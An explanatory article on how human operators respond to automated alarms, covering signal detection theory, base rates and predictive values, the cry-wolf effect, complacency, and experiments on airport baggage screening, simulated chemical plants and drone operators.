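# How people respond to automated alarms: false alarms, complacency and the human role in classification

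## What an alarm system asks of the person who watches it

An automated alarm system has sensors, a rule that classifies their readings, and a signal, usually a light, a sound or a mark on a screen, that alerts a person when a reading matches the rule. Such systems monitor aircraft, chemical plants, hospital patients, passenger baggage and computer networks. In most of these settings, the system only classifies, and a human operator decides what to do and is responsible for the result. Human factors research, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, has long examined how operators behave in this role.

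At airport security, a screener checks X-ray images of cabin bags one by one for bombs, guns and knives. An explosives detection system analyses the same images and draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosive material. The frame is an alarm, or alert, and it may surround a bomb or something harmless. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that current detectors flag 75% to 90% of explosives and raise a false alarm on 6% to 20% of bags that contain none.

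When a frame appears, the screener can comply and send the bag to a colleague for a search, ignore the frame and let the bag through, or cross-check by examining the framed area and judging from the image itself whether the alarm is right. When no frame appears, as with most bags, the screener can likewise treat the bag as cleared, order a search anyway, or study the image as closely as if there were no detector.

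The explosives detector does not detect knives, so a bag that sets off no alarm has been cleared only of explosives. A frame can also appear around a harmless object while a knife lies elsewhere in the bag, which researchers call a miscue. CASRA (2025), a Zurich centre for research on security screening, reports that some systems now highlight guns and knives as well. It has run an eye-tracking experiment, partly to find out whether screeners concentrate less when they use such a system.

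### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, is a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. It sorts a detector's results by whether the event occurred and whether the alarm sounded. Schuler's University of Michigan doctoral thesis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), illustrates the four combinations with 100 cases, 40 of which contain a real event.

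| | Event present | Event absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | Hit: 32 | False alarm: 24 |
| Alarm silent | Miss: 8 | Correct rejection: 36 |

This detector sounds for 32 of the 40 real events, a hit rate of 80%, and for 24 of the 60 cases in which nothing is wrong, a false alarm rate of 40%. It classifies 68 of the 100 cases correctly. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 24 out of 56 here. Unlike the false alarm rate, that share changes with the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs. A base rate of 40% suits a laboratory, but real hazards are usually much rarer, as Schuler notes. Experimenters raise their frequency to have something to measure.

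These figures depend on two properties of the detector. Its sensitivity, written d′, is how well it separates events from non-events, and better sensors or algorithms raise it. Its threshold is the strength of evidence at which it sounds, which the designer can adjust. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, so a designer who cannot improve the sensitivity can only trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse. Huegli and colleagues observe that designers usually prefer a low threshold to catch more targets. That preference is understandable for a bomb detector, but the operator then has to sort out the false alarms.

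The table describes only the detector. The outcome also depends on the operator, who may ignore the alarm after a hit or find the event unaided after a miss.

### Compliance, reliance and cross-checking

The human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance. Compliance is taking the action that a sounding alarm indicates, and reliance is refraining from action, or from checking, while the alarm is silent. For example, some cockpits have a light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by turning on the carburettor heat when the light comes on, and relies on the light by leaving the heat off because it is dark.

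*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) first suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance, as two possible dimensions of users' trust in a warning system. Meyer treated them as two forms of response in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Drnec, Marathe and colleagues likewise define both terms by observable behaviour in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016), and leave open whether trust or something else underlies it.

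People sometimes obey an alarm they have reason to doubt, because ignoring a real warning could be much worse. *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report (Wiener and Curry, 1980), describes a Texas International DC-9 that was accelerating for takeoff at Denver when its stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off at about 150 knots. Airspeed and pitch were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before. They still aborted, because continuing in an aircraft that could not fly would have meant a much worse accident. The DC-9 ran off the end of the runway and was severely damaged, and some people were injured, none fatally.

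Wiener and Curry also describe a crew who did not comply with a warning when they should have. Their aircraft was descending to land far too fast, and the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots to a dangerous approach to terrain, sounded three times. The captain continued the approach, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above the reference speed, touched down about halfway along and ran off the far end.

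A crash near Miami in December 1972 is harder to classify. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 left the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet while they worked on a faulty landing gear light. The autopilot disengaged, the aircraft began a slow descending spiral, and nobody noticed before it hit the ground. The crew had relied on a system that seemed to be working, but they also didn't respond to an altitude chime that the cockpit voice recorder picked up.

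To cross-check an alarm, an operator needs other evidence, such as a photograph, a video feed or a visit to the machine. Schuler describes how such evidence adds a step to the decision. After weighing whether to follow or discard the alarm, the operator considers whether to verify it first. Verification reduces uncertainty, but it takes effort and delays the response, and most operators have other work that suffers meanwhile. It can also be impractical. The Denver pilots' instruments contradicted the alarm, but the pilots had only a split second to decide whether to believe them.

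Researchers measure compliance in different ways. Huegli and colleagues define it as the share of images with an alarm on which the screener reports a target, whether or not one is there. This includes cases in which the screener studied the framed area and agreed with the detector. Schuler separates "blind" compliance from cross-checking. The same compliance rate can therefore reflect different behaviour in two studies.

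### What the machine does and what it leaves to the person

Schuler adopts a scheme from 2000 in which the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. At the checkpoint, the X-ray scanner acquires the image and the detection algorithm analyses it. A rule that every framed bag must go to a search would automate the third stage, and a conveyor that diverted the bag would automate the fourth. Alarms belong to the second stage, because the detector infers something about the state of the world but a person still chooses what to do.

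Huegli and colleagues explain that airports use the same explosives detector in two ways. Under "on-screen alarm resolution", the screener inspects the image and decides whether the alarm is correct. Under "automated decision", every bag with an alarm goes straight to secondary screening, where another screener tests it for traces of explosives or opens it. The alarm is then a decision rather than advice, so no screener can wrongly dismiss a true alarm on the screen, but every false alarm leads to a search. Some countries keep on-screen resolution because the false alarms would otherwise slow the checkpoint.

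A detector that acts on its own classification, instead of only alerting a person, can still leave that person with a problem to solve. Some twin-engine propeller aircraft have an autofeather, which senses a loss of engine power during takeoff and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow. It is meant to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. Wiener and Curry report that on a Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism set off the device on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and the flight ended in a fatal ditching in the Pacific. The detector had made an ordinary false classification, but it had already acted on it, so the crew had to work out why their aircraft had changed.

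Alarms also differ in whether they report a state or command an action. "Oil pressure low" reports a state and leaves the operator to find the remedy, while "Shut down the engine" is a command. A command brings the system close to the third stage, since the machine has already selected the action. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, saw little value in commands. If the operator merely passes an instruction on to the controls, the computer could just as well activate a more reliable device, and people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves. However, a command can spare the operator a diagnosis when there is no time for one. The wording alone does not determine the kind of alarm, because an employer's rules can turn a report into a command. In the fast landing, the airline's procedures required the crew to act on the ground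 proximity alerts.

### Why aviation and process control met the problem first

Both industries run fast or dangerous processes that computers could control early on, and both kept people at hand for abnormal conditions. Wiener and Curry wrote that by 1980, cheap microprocessors had changed the question for cockpit designers from whether they could automate a function to whether they should. Fuel prices also encouraged automation. An analysis of one large American airline found that a 3% fuel saving could raise its profits by 23%.

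Warnings accumulated because designers tended to add an alert for any condition that had figured in a recent serious crash. The number of warnings and caution alerts rose from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the later 747, and from 172 on the DC-8 to 418 on the DC-10. Wiener and Curry pointed out that these alerts were themselves a form of automation. An autopilot automates control and leaves the pilot to monitor the computer, while an alarm automates monitoring, so the computer monitors the pilot. An aircraft can have a lot of one kind of automation and little of the other.

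Wiener and Curry judged the ground proximity warning system very favourably on balance. Pilots often denounced it for its false alarms, but accidents in which aircraft struck terrain had fallen dramatically since Congress required the device in 1974. Wiener and Curry called for research into why alarms go unheeded, under what conditions operators check whether an alarm is valid, and whether automation lulls people into low alertness.

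Airlines already called that last worry complacency. One flight training manager wrote that good first officers showed "inactivity or complacency" when they moved to the older 707 after eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline doubled part of their training time. Wiener doubted whether the word explained much, and in 1981 he gave a paper at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" (cited in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). Experiments were slow to come, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

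Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had by then made the theoretical case, drawing on the process industries. Bainbridge argued that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. Watching is difficult because, Bainbridge held, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but somebody must notice when the alarms fail, and an operator who has seen them work properly for a long time will not watch them closely. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since people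 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the operator who monitors the computer "has been given an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. If it considers more variables and works faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the operator's judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to approve them.

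That objection is strongest when the operator sees only the detector's output, or the same data that the detector already handles better. A screener who can recognise a harmless object inside the red frame, or a pilot with a normal airspeed reading during a stall warning, has evidence that the detector did not use and may be able to correct it. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea, that a solution can enlarge the problem it is meant to solve, to human factors engineering itself and its usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation.

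In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways the relation between operator and machine goes wrong. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse, which is close to what Bainbridge complained of, is when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine.

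The terms misuse and disuse assume that there is a right amount of use, which researchers have defined in more than one way. Under a definition by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Schuler, people err when they distrust an aid that is more accurate than they are or trust one that is less accurate. By that definition, a screener's behaviour alone can't show whether someone who often overrules the detector is guilty of disuse or using good judgement. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and said they often occur because designers set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is.

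## Why most alarms for rare events are false

An operator who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That probability depends on the base rate of the event as well as on the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate. When events are rare, it can be very low even for a good detector.

### Two overlapping distributions

Detectors make errors because the same reading can come from an event or from harmless conditions. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. On their simplified scale, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A graph of how often each pressure occurs in the two groups has two humps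 that overlap in the middle.

In the standard version of signal detection theory, the event and non-event distributions are both normal with the same spread, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The threshold is a point on the scale. The hit rate is the share of the event distribution above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of the non-event distribution above it. Because the same threshold applies to both distributions, lowering it raises both rates.

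An analyst who knows the two rates can calculate the sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A detector with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has z values of 1.28 and −1.28, so d′, the difference between them, is 2.56. This detector's threshold lies exactly halfway between the two peaks. If a designer lowered the threshold until the detector caught 98.5% of events, the detector would also sound for 35% of non-events, and d′ would still be 2.56.

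The likelihood ratio β measures how strict a threshold is. It is the height of the event curve divided by the height of the non-event curve at the threshold. In the glaucoma example, a pressure of 30 is about twice as likely in a diseased eye as in a healthy one, so a threshold at 30 has a β of about 2. A pressure of 20 is about half as likely in a diseased eye, so a threshold there has a β of about one half. The detector with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a β of 1.

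### From the detector's rates to the value of an alarm

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that an event is real, given that the alarm sounded. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that there is no event, given that the alarm is silent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives both values from the hit rate H, the false alarm rate F and the base rate p.

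Out of all cases, a share p are events, and the detector sounds for a share H of these. True alarms therefore make up p × H of all cases. The remaining 1 − p are non-events, and the detector sounds for a share F of them, so false alarms make up (1 − p) × F. The PPV is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The same reasoning for the silent cases divides the correct rejections by all the silences:

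NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

The first formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an event by H/F, which is 9 for a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate. Even odds become 9 to 1, so the alarm is probably right, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 9 to 999, so the alarm is almost certainly wrong.

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, point out that the hit and false alarm rates don't change unless the detector or the two kinds of case change, so they are easy to print in a specification. The predictive values depend on the base rate. As events become rarer, the PPV falls and the NPV rises. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, add that operators can form a rough idea of the predictive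 values from experience, but not of the hit and false alarm rates.

### A hundred thousand bags

Suppose the detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate screens 100,000 bags a day. The table compares a day when 100 bags contain a target with a day when 24,000 do. The second figure matches the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, in which 24% of the X-ray images contained a prohibited article.

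| | 100 targets | 24,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 21,600 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 7,600 |
| Misses | 10 | 2,400 |
| Correct rejections | 89,910 | 68,400 |
| PPV | 0.9% | 74% |
| NPV | 99.99% | 96.6% |

The detector classifies 90% of the bags correctly in both columns. About three alarms in four are real when there are 24,000 targets, but only one in 112 is real when there are 100. Nearly all the silences in the first column are correct, but 99.9% of the bags were harmless to begin with, so the operator learns little from a silent detector.

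To find 90 of the 100 targets at the lower base rate and have half its alarms be real, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms on 99,900 harmless bags, a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. That would require a d′ of about 4.4 instead of 2.56. Without better sensitivity, a designer could reach a PPV of 50% only by raising the threshold, and the detector would then find about 14 of the 100 targets, with about 14 false alarms. This is why Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) wrote in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that the PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

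Real explosives detectors, which have hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20%, do no better. The published ranges do not show which hit rate belongs with which false alarm rate. If the lowest rates go together and the highest rates go together, the two extremes have d′ values of about 2.2 and 2.1 and differ mainly in their thresholds. Huegli and colleagues expect detectors based on computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image, to reach at least 80% hits with at most 5% false alarms.

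| Detector | PPV with 100 targets in 100,000 bags | PPV with 24,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 75% hits, 6% false alarms | 1.2% | 80% |
| 90% hits, 20% false alarms | 0.4% | 59% |
| 80% hits, 5% false alarms | 1.6% | 83% |

Even 100 bombs in 100,000 bags is far more than any airport sees. Swets and colleagues cite a 1989 estimate for a plastic explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration was considering. If it detected 95% of bombs and gave false alarms for 5% of bags without one, it would have produced 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies roughly one bomb in 95 million bags.

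The same arithmetic applies outside airports. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of a car's collision warnings would precede a real one, even with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. Adding a second test may not be enough. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening of a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom carried the virus. On estimates from 1991, an employee who tested positive on both the screening test and the more conclusive confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected.

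In many workplaces, the operator also influences the base rate. A good plant operator corrects small deviations before they become faults, so the alarm system has fewer faults to detect. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, demonstrated this effect in a process control experiment. For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm in 10% of fault-free periods. If faults arise in 10% of a careless operator's working periods, the detector has a PPV of 50%. If they arise in 1% of a skilled colleague's periods, the same detector has a PPV of about 8%. The skilled operator therefore has more reason to doubt an alarm, and an employer who compared how often the two respond to alarms could easily mistake the skilled operator for the negligent one.

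### Where the threshold should be

A low PPV does not prove that a threshold is wrong. The best threshold depends on how rare events are and on how much is at stake in each kind of case. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the formula in 1954, and Swets and colleagues recommend it for diagnostic decisions in general:

Best β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)]

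The first factor is the odds against an event, which are high when events are rare and favor a strict threshold. The second is the ratio of how much the decision matters when the case is harmless to how much it matters when the event is real. If a miss would do serious harm, this ratio is small, which favors a lenient threshold.

At a base rate of one in 1,000, the first factor is 999. The next table applies the formula to a detector with a d′ of 2.56 screening 100,000 bags, 100 of which contain a target. For simplicity, it includes only the costs of errors.

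| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best β | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 8 | 3 or 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 65 | about 1,460 |
| 999 | 1 | 90 | 9,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 98 or 99 | about 35,000 |

A missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search, so many false alarms can be justified. If a miss is 999 times worse, the best threshold gives 111 false alarms for every true one. The weakest reading that sets off the alarm then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a bomb, which is just enough to justify a search. If the two errors were equally bad, the detector should almost never sound, since one that never sounded would classify about 99.9% of the bags correctly.

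These results depend on the stakes of each kind of error, which nobody can measure well. People rarely agree on how many unnecessary searches would be as bad as one missed bomb, and a tenfold difference in that number moves the false alarm rate from 10% to 35%. Swets and colleagues suggest estimating only the ratio of the stakes when the separate values are unavailable. They also report that few fields used the formula, although weather forecasters with commercial clients had adopted it by 1975.

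When nobody sets a threshold deliberately, it can take almost any value. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks with ultrasound and eddy currents. Although the technicians inspected the same specimens, their false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Each had their own idea of how much evidence justified reporting a crack.

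Letting users adjust the threshold is only a partial solution. People respond to probabilities and payoffs, but they tend to choose thresholds that are less extreme than the best ones, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". Botzer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to set the threshold of a detector that flagged faulty products. All the students knew the fault probability and the payoffs. One group also saw the hit and false alarm rates, another saw the predictive values, and a third saw neither. All three groups missed the best setting, but the students who saw the predictive values came closest.

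The formula also treats every true alarm as a success, as if the operator always responded. This limitation matters more for alarms with a human operator than for automatic ones. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the detector and the operator as two imperfect monitors of related evidence, and found that the best threshold for the detector alone is not the best for the pair. The best threshold for the pair depends on how the operator monitors and how much other work there is. If a lower threshold produces ten more true alarms but the operator begins to ignore alarms, the pair may find fewer targets than before.

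### The fail-safe habit

Most designers tend to prefer a very low alarm threshold rather than calculating one from base rates and the consequences of errors. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the "fail-safe approach" and blame it for the large number of false alarms in safety-related workplaces. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that detectors for rare hazards produce even more false alarms when designers also try to keep misses low.

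Swets and colleagues reported in 2000 that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers accepted this. A manufacturer can meet such a specification by lowering the detector's threshold, which produces more false alarms, rather than by improving the detector. At the extreme, an alarm that sounded constantly would have a hit rate of 100%.

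Much of the burden of a false alarm also falls on people whom the designer may not have considered. An aircraft that circles a busy airport before landing because of a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in wind near the ground, can strain air traffic control for several hours. Some years before 2000, the Federal Aviation Administration had collision-warning devices on airliners shut down because they distracted pilots and controllers. Officials wondered whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly.

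The problem is worse in a control room, which combines alarms from many designers. Suppose that a plant has 400 alarms, each of which sounds falsely once every 100 hours and guards against a fault that occurs once in ten years. Each designer could defend one false alarm every four days as acceptable for protection against a serious fault, but together the 400 alarms produce an average of four false alarms an hour. A real fault occurs about every nine days, after some 876 false alarms.

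No single designer has made an obvious mistake. Each treated a false alarm as a brief interruption, which would be accurate if the room had only one alarm. But the operator has limited attention for all 400, so each additional alarm makes the others harder to check. The formula for the best threshold could account for this only if someone chose all the thresholds together and based them on how much a false alarm actually disrupts work in the control room.

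### Why laboratory alarms are more often right

Realistic base rates would make most experiments on alarms impractically long. Huegli and colleagues showed each screener 534 test images, 128 of which contained a target. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a screener would have seen about one target every two sessions and needed about 240 sessions to see 128. Other experiments have even higher base rates. In Zhou's *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026), 30% of the images in a simulated subway checkpoint contained forbidden items, and half the products in Wiczorek and Meyer's simulated quality control task were faulty.

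Airports raise the frequency of targets by projecting stored images of prohibited items into the X-ray images of real bags and by sending people through screening with test objects. Even so, Huegli and colleagues put the resulting prevalence at only about 2% to 4%.

The share of a detector's alarms that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common targets are. Wiczorek and Meyer's better system had a d′ of 2.6, and nine out of ten of its alarms were right. Zhou's most reliable system had a d′ of 2.56 and gave 27 true and 7 false alarms per 100 images, so about 79% of its alarms were right. If only one bag in 1,000 contained a target, a detector with the same d′ and threshold as Zhou's would be right in fewer than 1% of its alarms. An operator who is told only that the detector is "90% reliable", meaning that it classifies 90% of cases correctly, cannot know how often its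 alarms will be right.

Compliance rates measured in the laboratory therefore do not carry over directly to work. It is sensible for a participant to follow an alarm that is right three times out of four, but a screener who did the same at a realistic base rate would order more than a hundred searches for each target found. Checking bags that set off no alarm is also more useful in the laboratory. With 24,000 targets in the baggage example, one in 30 of these bags contains a target, so a participant who keeps checking them will regularly find one. With 100 targets, only about one in 9,000 does.

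Some experiments test low predictive values, but these are usually still much higher than in the baggage example. Manzey and colleagues observe that PPVs below 0.5 are much more common in the field than in earlier experiments, and they tested values from 0.1 to 0.9. Their lowest value is still 11 times the PPV of the detector in the baggage example, where 100 of 100,000 bags contain a target. They varied the PPV by changing the base rate, so the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41 as the PPV rose. Differences in behaviour between their conditions could therefore partly reflect how often events occurred or how far participants could trust the absence of an alarm, as well as how often the alarms were right.

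Comparisons between groups that faced the same base rate are safer, since the artificial frequency affects both groups. In one such comparison, Huegli and colleagues found that screeners missed more knives when the detector produced miscues. They still expect the effect to be larger at a real checkpoint, because people who rarely encounter targets tend to miss more of them and may be more easily misled by a mark in the wrong place.

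## What operators do when an alarm sounds

Suppose an operator cannot check an alarm and can only respond to it or ignore it. Responding is a mistake if the alarm is false, so its average cost is (1 − PPV) times the cost of a needless response. Ignoring is a mistake if the alarm is true, so its average cost is PPV times the cost of ignoring a real event. Responding is the cheaper choice when

PPV > cost of a needless response / (cost of a needless response + cost of ignoring a real event)

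If ignoring a real event is as bad as responding needlessly, the operator should respond whenever the PPV is above 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off falls to 0.1. In the baggage example with 100 targets, where the PPV was 0.9%, searching every flagged bag makes sense only if missing a target is at least 111 times as bad as a needless search.

A designer weighs the same stakes when setting a threshold, but can consider how strong each reading is. The operator of a simple alarm learns only that a reading crossed the threshold, so they have no reason to treat one alarm differently from the next.

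### All, some or none

Under the rule, operators should therefore respond to every alarm or to none, which researchers call extreme responding. Many people instead respond to a share of alarms that roughly matches the share they believe are true. This is called probability matching, and it usually produces more errors.

If 100 alarms have a PPV of 0.75 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an operator who responds to every alarm makes 75 correct decisions. An operator who matches their response rate to the PPV responds to 75 alarms without knowing which are true, so about 56 of those responses are correct. About 6 of the 25 ignored alarms are false, which brings the average to 62.5 correct decisions. Matching therefore loses 12.5 correct decisions per 100 alarms, the largest loss at any PPV above 0.5. The loss is 8 at a PPV of 0.9 and zero at 0.5.

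Matching can do more harm when misses are serious. If the PPV is 0.25 and a miss is ten times as harmful as a needless response, responding to all of 100 alarms produces 75 needless responses. Matching does as much harm as about 206 needless responses, because the operator ignores about 19 real events.

The name "cry-wolf effect" goes back to a 1984 book by Breznitz on the psychology of false alarms. Later experimenters looked for the positive predictive value (PPV) at which the effect begins. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of a 1995 experiment by Getty, Swets and colleagues, most responses were quick at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and most were slow at 0.25.

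*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm Responses* (Bliss, 1993) measured how often and how fast people responded to alarms. Bliss and two colleagues published this doctoral research as an article in 1995. In the study, 138 students worked on other tasks while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, while about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task changed response rates only modestly.

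Psychologists disagree about whether matching is a limitation of human reasoning or a sensible way to handle uncertainty. Someone who suspects a pattern in the alarms has a reason to respond to some and not others. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people also respond to some alarms as a compromise, because they feel uneasy about ignoring them all.

### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

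Manzey and colleagues tested 256 students in four experiments on a simulated plant control room. As containers of a chemical passed a checkpoint, a detector showed a green light to indicate a good product or a red one to indicate a faulty product. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they ordered supplies by working out the difference between two numbers. The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Each experiment had five groups with different base rates of faulty products, which gave positive predictive values (PPVs) of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

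A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the rational choice was to follow alarms when more than half of them were correct (a PPV above 0.5). Participants first practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the detector's true counts of hits, misses and false alarms, so their later decisions are unlikely to be explained by not knowing the odds.

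In the first experiment, 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of 100 containers, they responded to about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and to almost all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, the average response rates looked like nearly perfect probability matching, but 16 of the 35 people in those groups ignored more than 90% of alarms and three complied with every alarm. The other 16 responded to some alarms and tended to exceed the matching rate, averaging 20%, 47% and 66% at PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

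Under these rules, ignoring alarms produced the most correct decisions when the PPV was below 0.5. It also left more time for the ordering task, on which the three low-PPV groups did better than the other two. So a cry-wolf effect can be a rational response to a poor alarm, although Manzey and colleagues add that it isn't rational with respect to safety.

The second experiment, with 80 participants, added a button that opened an image of the container's heat distribution. The image was always accurate, but checking it took about eight seconds, during which the participant could not place orders. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most at a PPV of 0.5, where they were least certain, and to check little at 0.1 and 0.9. Instead, participants checked nearly all alarms at 0.1 and 0.3, and checking remained the most common response up to 0.7. Nobody in the two groups with the lowest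 PPVs ignored more than 90% of alarms. Oddly, participants made better decisions with less reliable alarms. They handled 98% of alarms correctly at a PPV of 0.1 and 82% at 0.7, where they more often complied without checking.

Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", but under the experiment's scoring it wasted few points. At a PPV of 0.1, a block contained about four true alarms, so checking alarms instead of ignoring them all could gain about 16 points. The low-PPV groups completed 14 fewer orders per block than the corresponding groups in the first experiment, which lost them about 21 points. At a PPV of 0.5, a block contained about 26 true alarms, so checking would have gained over 100 points for the same loss of orders.

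Participants were also less willing to risk a miss than a needless response. An alarm with a PPV of 0.1 is as predictable as one with a PPV of 0.9, because someone who always picks the likelier answer will be wrong one time in ten with either. Yet people mostly complied at 0.9 and checked at 0.1, although the scoring gave them no reason to treat the two alarms differently. They may have imagined what a miss would mean in a real chemical plant, or they may have found it easier to forgive themselves for acting mistakenly than for mistakenly failing to act.

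In the third experiment, 60 participants had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which lengthened a check to about 14 seconds. Every group checked somewhat less often, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Only three participants ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Extra work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 participants also had to open and close valves in the right order to replace coolant. The group with a PPV of 0.1 now ignored most alarms, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. The group with a PPV of 0.7 complied with most alarms without checking.

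| Time needed for a check | Other tasks | Most common response at PPV 0.1 | At PPV 0.5 | At PPV 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check possible | 1 | Ignore | Respond to some | Comply |
| 8 seconds | 1 | Check | Check | Check |
| 14 seconds | 1 | Check | Check | Check |
| 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore | Check | Comply |

The simulation made responding and checking easier than they are in most workplaces. A response took only a click or two, whereas a real one may mean shutting down equipment, so the compliance rates at high PPVs are probably higher than they would be in practice. Checking always revealed whether an alarm was true, and nobody knows how much less informative checks could be before people stopped making them.

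### When a check is worth its cost

Schuler extends the rational rule to operators who can check, using a proposal by Yang. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worthwhile when it costs less than the average loss from complying blindly and also less than the average loss from ignoring the alarm:

cost of a check < (1 − PPV) × cost of a needless response

cost of a check < PPV × cost of ignoring a real event

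Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a check, 10 to a needless response and 100 to an ignored event. The operator should then check every alarm whose PPV is between 0.01 and 0.9. When misses are serious and checks take little effort, a person who checks hundreds of false alarms may be acting reasonably.

Schuler tested the rule with 125 university students, who played drone operators. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an automated aid reported whether a set of four images contained a threat. To look at the images, they had to leave the tracking display. Students earned up to five points for a correct report and none for a wrong one. Their tracking scores averaged 3.97 points lower on trials when they checked the images, so under the rule checking was never worthwhile, and they should have complied with every alarm if the PPV was above 0.5 and ignored every alarm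 if it was below. They did not know the PPV in advance and had to learn it over 100 trials. The table shows how their responses to alarms changed between the first and last quarters of the session.

| PPV | Complied without checking | Ignored without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 0.33 | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 0.46 | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
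| 0.57 | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 0.67 | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

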